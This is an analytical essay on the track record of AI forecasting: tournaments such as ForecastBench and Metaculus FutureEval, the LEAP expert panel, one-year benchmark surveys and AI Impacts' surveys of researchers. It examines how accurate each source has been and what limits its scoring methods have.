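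ForecastBench draws half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. The institute cared more about the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions too.

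"Parity" here means that the institute could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between them 41 per cent of the time. The human data, fixed since mid-2024, are also limited. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that they come from 39 superforecasters, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved two years later. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise them. The intelligence tournament's randomised experiments support this objection, since they found that teams beat individuals.

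Every person and AI system answering the market questions could see a recent market price. Dominus compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after he corrected for running so many tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Most AI entries would therefore have scored better by submitting the price. These findings don't undermine Cassi's result, but they are a reason not to assume that AI systems in general forecast as well as the best people.

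Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison called FutureEval, in which people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots were compared with the professionals.

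It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the results. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals gave a higher probability to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure alongside the earlier ones.

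| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the right answer about 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7 per cent as much, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals keep some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten still beat every individual bot in the summer. The result also depends on picking good bots. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, because a combined forecast gains little from members that are less accurate than the rest.

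A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks the bots' advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question, for example, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

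### Why the skill transfers poorly to AI

Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting research closely, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that forecasters who are this good at elections and petrol prices do not do well on AI. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" and says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000, and each carries a million-dollar prize.

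AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems. If that counts as a "yes", which depends on the question's wording, the 5 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof by a person and a machine together would not qualify. The median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A question that accepted substantial help from AI would have a different answer, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave that version a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

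The pattern goes back at least to 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50. Two accounts of his contests agree that every group underestimated progress but differ on which group did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues write that superforecasters made the largest errors, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. The accounts may be describing different years or different experts.

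One likely cause is that tournaments teach forecasters to expect little change, and reward them for it. In the spring FutureEval contest, 67 per cent of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and about 70 per cent do on Metaculus generally. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to lean towards the status quo because change is usually slow. That is excellent advice for predicting whether a minister will resign by June, but a forecaster who applied it to MATH in 2021 would have been badly wrong.

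The Millennium Prize question shows how starting from a past rate leads to a number like 5 per cent. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since 2000, a rate of about 4 per cent a year. Someone who started there and moved up a little for recent progress in AI would arrive at roughly the superforecasters' number. But the rate describes how fast people solve such problems without much help from machines, and that was what had begun to change. In an interview, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than others, but that whether it was harder would depend on how accurate people's forecasts proved.

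AI forecasters probably share this weakness. De Neufville admires their ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. This works well for Ethiopian elections but much less well for events without a useful history. Relying on base rates would also explain why AI systems err about AI in the same direction as other forecasters, so that adding them to the pool has not removed the error.

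Superforecasters may have underestimated the AI systems that compete with them. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on a panel in February 2026 expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Five months later, the institute reported parity. The superforecasters' estimate was the closest of the three, and many of them had warned that the benchmark's design would make an early AI win less meaningful than it sounded.

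Specialist knowledge seems to help somewhat. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander says that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on the course of AI, and results from the 2022 tournament support this. But the experts in that tournament still forecast poorly: they assigned an average probability of only 24.6 per cent to the outcomes that occurred.

Some of the experts Alexander consulted deny that there is an anomaly, and their case is stronger than a list of failed forecasts suggests. People remember the forecasts that AI progress exceeded and forget the ones that turned out about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most of the benchmarks it covered. A bias is easy to correct only if its size stays the same from year to year, and a reader who had responded to earlier misses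 by raising every AI forecast sharply would have overshot on several of these benchmarks.

It will also take a long time to find out who is good at forecasting AI. The intelligence tournament could identify superforecasters because it had hundreds of questions about largely unrelated events, so getting one right by luck did not make a forecaster more likely to get the others right. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. But most AI milestones depend on the same pace of progress, so whoever scores best after a fast year may simply be someone who always expects fast progress, and it would take a slow year to distinguish that from skill.

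## Panels asked about the next year or two of AI progress

A forecaster who predicts next December's benchmark scores will know within about a year how accurate she was. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, invited its readers and followers to make forecasts of this kind for 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports 421 respondents between 30 November and 20 January. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, according to Epoch AI. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

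### Forecasts for 2025

Five of the questions asked for the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of the year. The starting scores below include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column gives the rise the median respondent forecast as a percentage of the actual rise.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
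|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

These are good results for a year in which most of the scores changed a lot. The SWE-bench forecast missed by only seven points, but respondents expected nearly twice the improvement that took place. They expected too little improvement on Cybench, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent, which doubled the forecast's error.

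The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 per cent too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other in the combined median. If the survey had closed in mid-December, it would have been another case of forecasters underestimating AI.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

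(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent, though three related questions can't show much. A fourth question, on persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

Respondents did worst on revenue and public opinion. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the current rate of income, projected over a year) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue rose to about 4.8 times that figure.

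They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.45 per cent to 0.625 per cent, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Nardo (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, arguing that people who forecast AI's abilities well did so mostly by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, a method that works less well for politics, the economy and culture. This explanation fits the result on public opinion. It fits the revenue result less well, because respondents did extend a trend there, but the trend steepened.

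Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained the SWE-bench result 87 per cent of the time, the Cybench result 70 per cent and the revenue result 58 per cent. The average across all seven numerical questions was 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent expected from good calibration. But everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so the more than a hundred ranges per question provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

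Unlike RAND's experts in 1964, these forecasters could build a personal track record. The organisers published a leaderboard, on which the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and participants could choose whether to appear by name. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he promised to keep his own place anonymous. That stopped him from advertising a good result, but someone with no forecasts in the contest would have been a better judge. The ranking also favoured late entrants. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the 138 people who had answered before o3.

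Survey respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, but the survey gives little support for concluding that AI is on course for that date. The AI Futures Project describes that conclusion as a naive reading. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

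### The design of LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute puts checkable questions to a larger and more varied group every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, started in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Tetlock and Karger describe a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

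People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of the experts invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they will do the most good, made up 14 per cent of those invited and 28 per cent of those who answered. The institute gives underrepresented groups more weight and overrepresented groups less, and reports that this hardly changes the main results. However, weighting cannot correct for people declining because of their views. Expert participation also fell by 23 per cent between the first and second surveys, but only 4 per cent between the second and third.

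Each survey has five or six questions with dates, background figures and written criteria for the answer. For a yes-or-no question, panelists give a probability. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give a median, a figure they think the result has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and a figure they think it has a 75 per cent chance of falling below. These numbers describe each panelist's own uncertainty, whereas the medians and quartiles that Gordon and Helmer reported described the spread of opinion across a panel.

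Proper scoring rules exist for answers like these. The usual rule for the high figure sets a penalty of 0.75 for every point by which the result exceeds the figure and 0.25 for every point by which it falls short. Suppose a panelist's high figure for a benchmark is 50 per cent. Her penalty would be 30 if the result were 90 and 5 if it were 30. Raising her figure by a point adds 0.25 to the penalty if the result falls below it and takes off 0.75 if the result lies above. Her expected penalty is lowest at the figure she thinks the result has a 75 per cent chance of falling below, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

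Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. It keeps the criteria for explanations secret so that participants can't tailor their explanations to them. Superforecasters spend the most time, a median of 90 minutes per survey compared with 44 for experts.

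The Forecasting Research Institute scores forecasts strictly by the wording of the question. In the spring of 2026 the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Panelists who read the wording carefully deserve to be scored on it, even if many readers would call the suspension a "yes" in spirit. A looser reading would let the institute choose the answer after the event.

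Some LEAP questions depend on what the panel itself will say in 2030 rather than on outside events. The institute at first misreported the answers to one of these questions as probabilities.

### LEAP's first results

By early December 2026 the institute did not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel. But its reports and later events show how several of the forecasts are turning out, and most were too low.

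In late 2025 panelists predicted the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The forecasts were still wrong, but on a test this small a few lucky solutions can make progress look much faster than it is.

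Another question asked about time horizons, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. When a survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

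The forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. In the summer of 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score would reach 75 per cent by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50 per cent. The best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Todd, who sits on the panel, also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. The miss may be due more to the data than to the forecasters. The institute had given panelists a baseline of 2 per cent for 2024, but the researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent. A forecaster who said 4 per cent could have expected the share to double in a year or to stay the same, depending on the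 baseline they used.

The panel's best-known forecast is harder to judge. In LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025), which 277 experts answered, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, a year after the survey, but that formal validation could take several years.

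If the question resolves "yes", the 60 per cent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. It would have scored the same if the first solution had arrived in 2039, because a question with a single distant deadline barely penalises a forecaster for expecting an event far too late. Forecasts with shorter deadlines reveal more about timing. Aigazine, a news site, gives the experts' figure for 2030 as 20 per cent, which would score 0.64. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 per cent, which would score 0.86.

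The experts' forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent for 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. The first group would score 0.04 or better and the second 0.49 or worse. Once the institute publishes each expert's accuracy, it can test whether those who did well on this question also did well on the others.

These early results probably make the panel look more pessimistic than a full record would. A benchmark record can only rise, so a forecast for December can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until December has passed. The questions already settled therefore include a disproportionate number of underestimates. This can't explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath, but it is a reason to wait for the remaining questions to be settled.

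LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also record how they change their minds, which collections of published predictions rarely do. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, repeating a question from its first survey. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

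### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. In an October 2026 article, he reviewed the 18 months since then and concluded that almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated AI progress. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

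| Quantity | Earlier forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours passed in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

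Todd openly reports his own errors. His forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average for the panel and still far too low. His median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, was if anything too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he counts that as correct. He notes that progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

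But the article is a much weaker way to rank forecasters than a tournament. It mixes Todd's LEAP forecasts, which have dates and ranges, with figures from his 2025 essay that he says were not formal forecasts. He judges that about three of the essay's figures were on track and three or four were too slow. Hines also used "on track" for forecasts whose dates had not arrived, and the phrase leaves similar room for generous scoring here. Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon may well prove right, but it had not resolved by October.

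He applies no scoring rule, so a reader can't tell how much worse the superforecasters did than the experts, or whether a group that missed one question badly should rank below a group that missed two narrowly. He also chose the items himself. The groups did not all answer the same questions at the same time, and someone who forecasts six months later has six more months of evidence. His order reverses on some LEAP questions. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert did.

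Nearly all of the large misses also share a cause, since better models raise scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen time horizons and bring in customers. If eight such questions had an average correlation of 0.6, they would give about as much evidence as one and a half independent questions. Todd's figures show that AI advanced faster than most people expected over one 18-month period, but they can't show who forecasts AI best.

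### Why the one-year medians did better

The median respondent to the 2025 survey came close on most benchmarks, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and LEAP's forecasts for 2030 were much too low. The obvious explanation is that errors about growth compound. If forecasters expect revenue to triple every year and it instead multiplies by 4.8 each year, their forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about 4 after three.

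A longer span also allows more time for the trend to change. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but if the faster trend continues, the error grows from small over a few months to large over several years. He also treated each percentage point gained on a benchmark as equal progress, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent may represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

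Still, the length of the forecast can't be the whole explanation. LEAP's panelists missed the time-horizon record by months, not years. In the winter of 2024–25, the median survey respondent expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting in or after August 2025, had more information than those respondents and was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, yet he expected only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The survey had recruited people who expected human-level AI by about 2030, and their median for 2025 may have been accurate because that year happened to suit their assumptions.

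FrontierMath scores also rose faster in 2026 than their recent trend implied. Because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, one reasonable way to extend the trend is to use the odds of solving a problem, meaning the share solved divided by the share unsolved. OpenAI's o3 scored about 24 per cent in the company's own tests, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7 per cent. Between those scores and the 40.7 per cent reached at the end of 2025, the odds grew by a factor of between 2.2 and 3, depending on the starting score. The same growth in 2026 would have produced a score of 60 to 67 per cent by December. AI systems had reached 94 per cent by September, so even a forecaster who extended the trend from the right figure would have predicted much too low a score.

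The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran their survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its respondents knew about the fast progress of 2025 but not about the faster progress that followed. If their median forecasts also prove accurate, that will be evidence that the first survey's success came from skill rather than luck.

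## Long-range surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts and its academic colleagues write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and ask them when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. Unlike tournaments and monthly panels, the survey doesn't depend on people willing to forecast regularly. It was run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and at the end of 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

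### Who answers

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first survey. They contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the later rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022, 738 researchers took part, 17 per cent of those contacted. In 2023 the organisers expanded from two publication venues to six and received responses from 2,778 people, 15 per cent of those contacted.

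The response rate was 15 per cent, compared with only 4 per cent for a similar survey of AI researchers. The rate matters less than whether the people who ignored the email think differently from those who answered. The organisers try to prevent such a difference by paying respondents (usually $50 in 2023) and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk have no special reason to reply.

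Respondents in 2016 averaged 2,740 citations, against 4,528 in a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues call such differences small, though respondents had about 40 percent fewer citations. But they also found that heavily cited researchers did not expect human-level AI any sooner or later than others. Forecasts varied far more with where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in 74. In 2023 the Asian group was somewhat less likely than average to respond, so the combined date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded.

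### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. Some estimate the probability that machines will reach a milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Others are given fixed probabilities, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and name the year by which they think the milestone is that likely to have been reached.

Researchers give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked to name years or probabilities, though the two methods should produce the same curve. In 2023, those who named years gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the answers of those who named probabilities implied 34 years. The organisers combine both sets of answers because nobody knows which method produces better forecasts.

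The organisers then fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and they choose the closest fit. It always climbs to 100 per cent eventually, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks the machine may never be built. The organisers then average everyone's curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

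In the 2023 survey, 2047 is the year by which respondents' average probability of human-level AI reaches 50 per cent, not the date given by the typical respondent. If three people put the chance by 2047 at 95, 30 and 25 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although two of the three think it unlikely. Similarly, the survey's 10 per cent chance by 2027 could come largely from a minority who were confident that human-level AI was close.

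Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. He reanalysed the 2023 data and released his code, so anyone can see how much other choices would change the answer.

### Two names for nearly the same event

The surveys' best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller, randomly chosen group answers one about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

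| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

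Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they note some differences in how the questions are presented. Only the first question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the second, respondents consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name an occupation they think would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

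AI Impacts deliberately replaced an earlier survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence with a more demanding one, so the earlier definition does not explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues use the earlier definition in their review of AI forecasting, describing high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much easier standard than automating every job, and it would make a long delay between the two reasonable. A separate survey in 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, used another definition, requiring machines to beat the median worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. A chart that combines dates from all these surveys will mix changes of opinion with changes of wording.

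### Grading the 2016 milestones

Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) graded those forecasts seven years later and found it hard to conclude anything other than "just right" about their timing. By his count, the experts expected six milestones too early and six too late. They predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did.

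His grades don't support such a clear result. By the dates in his table, six milestones arrived earlier than predicted and eight were late or overdue, three of them by a year or less. Two of the six early milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a 3D scene from a video, are listed as not yet achieved in his next table. Without them, the count is four early and eight late or overdue, which would suggest that the experts were a little too optimistic.

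The predictions also depend on how one reads the survey. Alexander used the median year by which respondents thought a milestone was as likely as not to be reached. Grace and colleagues combined the answers from both ways of asking the question, and often published different dates. The table below adds their waiting times to 2016 and rounds to the nearest year.

| Milestone | Published date | Date Alexander used | Year he judged it achieved |
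|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 |

Using the published dates, the essay prediction that impressed Alexander was three years too late. The experts' prediction of when AI would answer factual questions changes from a year too early to a year too late.

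The late milestones are also difficult to grade. The survey asks when something will be *feasible*, which in 2023 meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, but Alexander was mostly grading whether anyone had done it. His overdue milestones include beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which could go undone for years after becoming feasible if no lab was interested. It is much harder to prove that a milestone was not feasible than to prove that it was, which an achievement can do.

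The respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the middle of 2026. Alexander had marked nine of those 20 as achieved by June 2023, but nobody appears to have published a complete regrading since.

The largest error is already visible, though. In 2016 the most distant milestone was for AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, which the published medians put in 2059. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The milestone may not have been fully met, because it requires a machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs. But systems this capable would very probably beat undergraduates in the Putnam mathematics competition, which the same respondents expected AI to master around 2050.

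### What happened when AI Impacts asked again

The 2022 survey used the same milestones, but its forecasts were much worse. AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the respondents had predicted. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening as early as they did.

Some of the milestones had been met before the survey opened. An AI system had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. AI Impacts had kept such items so that it could compare the answers with those from 2016, and respondents may reasonably have assumed that a question about the future concerned something that hadn't happened. That assumption can't explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which respondents expected to take between four and ten years. According to the judges Alexander cites, ChatGPT met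 those five about three months after the survey closed.

Alexander suspects that people answer with a length of time that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year. If a moderately hard problem always sounds about six years away, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then solves it in 2023, the earlier forecast will look much more accurate, though both groups reasoned in the same way. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone became three years later. It would have shifted by six years if respondents had repeated the same waiting times, and not at all if they had kept their original dates.

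This makes the success of the 2016 forecasts look more like luck and casts doubt on what the headline dates measure. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence came 14 years closer, but the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compared over the same period moved further away. It is odd for researchers to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner but most of these tasks later, because machines can't do every task until they can do each one.

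(On mathematics, at least, the 2022 respondents corrected themselves in the right direction. By Alexander's figures, their median for publishable theorems came forward from 2066 to 2037.)

### A thirty-year wait that lasted under two

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

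A single forecast of 2054 would be off by 28 years. The median alone doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to an early solution. As a rough estimate, if the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2054 would imply about a 4.5 per cent chance by the end of 2026, which would give a Brier score of 0.91.

The question was harder to forecast than most, and many other forecasters also got it wrong. Still, these respondents were published AI researchers, and less than a year later the median expert on the LEAP panel came closer, giving a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The LEAP question was easier, though, and its experts had seen several more months of progress.

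The survey's results were also slow to appear. At the end of October 2025, ten months after the researchers answered, AI Impacts still listed them as "coming soon". When a forecast stays private for that long, the public can't use it as a warning, and critics can't challenge it until some of the evidence is in.

### Opinion or forecast

Respondents to these surveys lose nothing by being wrong. The organisers promise confidentiality and publish only combined results, so respondents never have to explain a wrong forecast. The organisers also don't follow the same people over time, and only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. When the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, the new date replaced the old one. Neither was scored, and the question could stay open for decades. The 2016 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance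 of success within nine years. That period has passed, but a 10 per cent forecast for something that doesn't happen incurs a Brier penalty of only 0.01.

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the milestones due within a decade would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". The survey's design made that unlikely, because each milestone went to between about 24 and 52 people. That works out at three or four milestones per respondent, far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

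The organisers defend the surveys as measurements of opinion. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes the answers as rough estimates and lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions among the project's main weaknesses. She argues that the answers are still useful. She says the surveys disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about human extinction, whether or not that worry is justified. She adds that governments must act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official is in charge.

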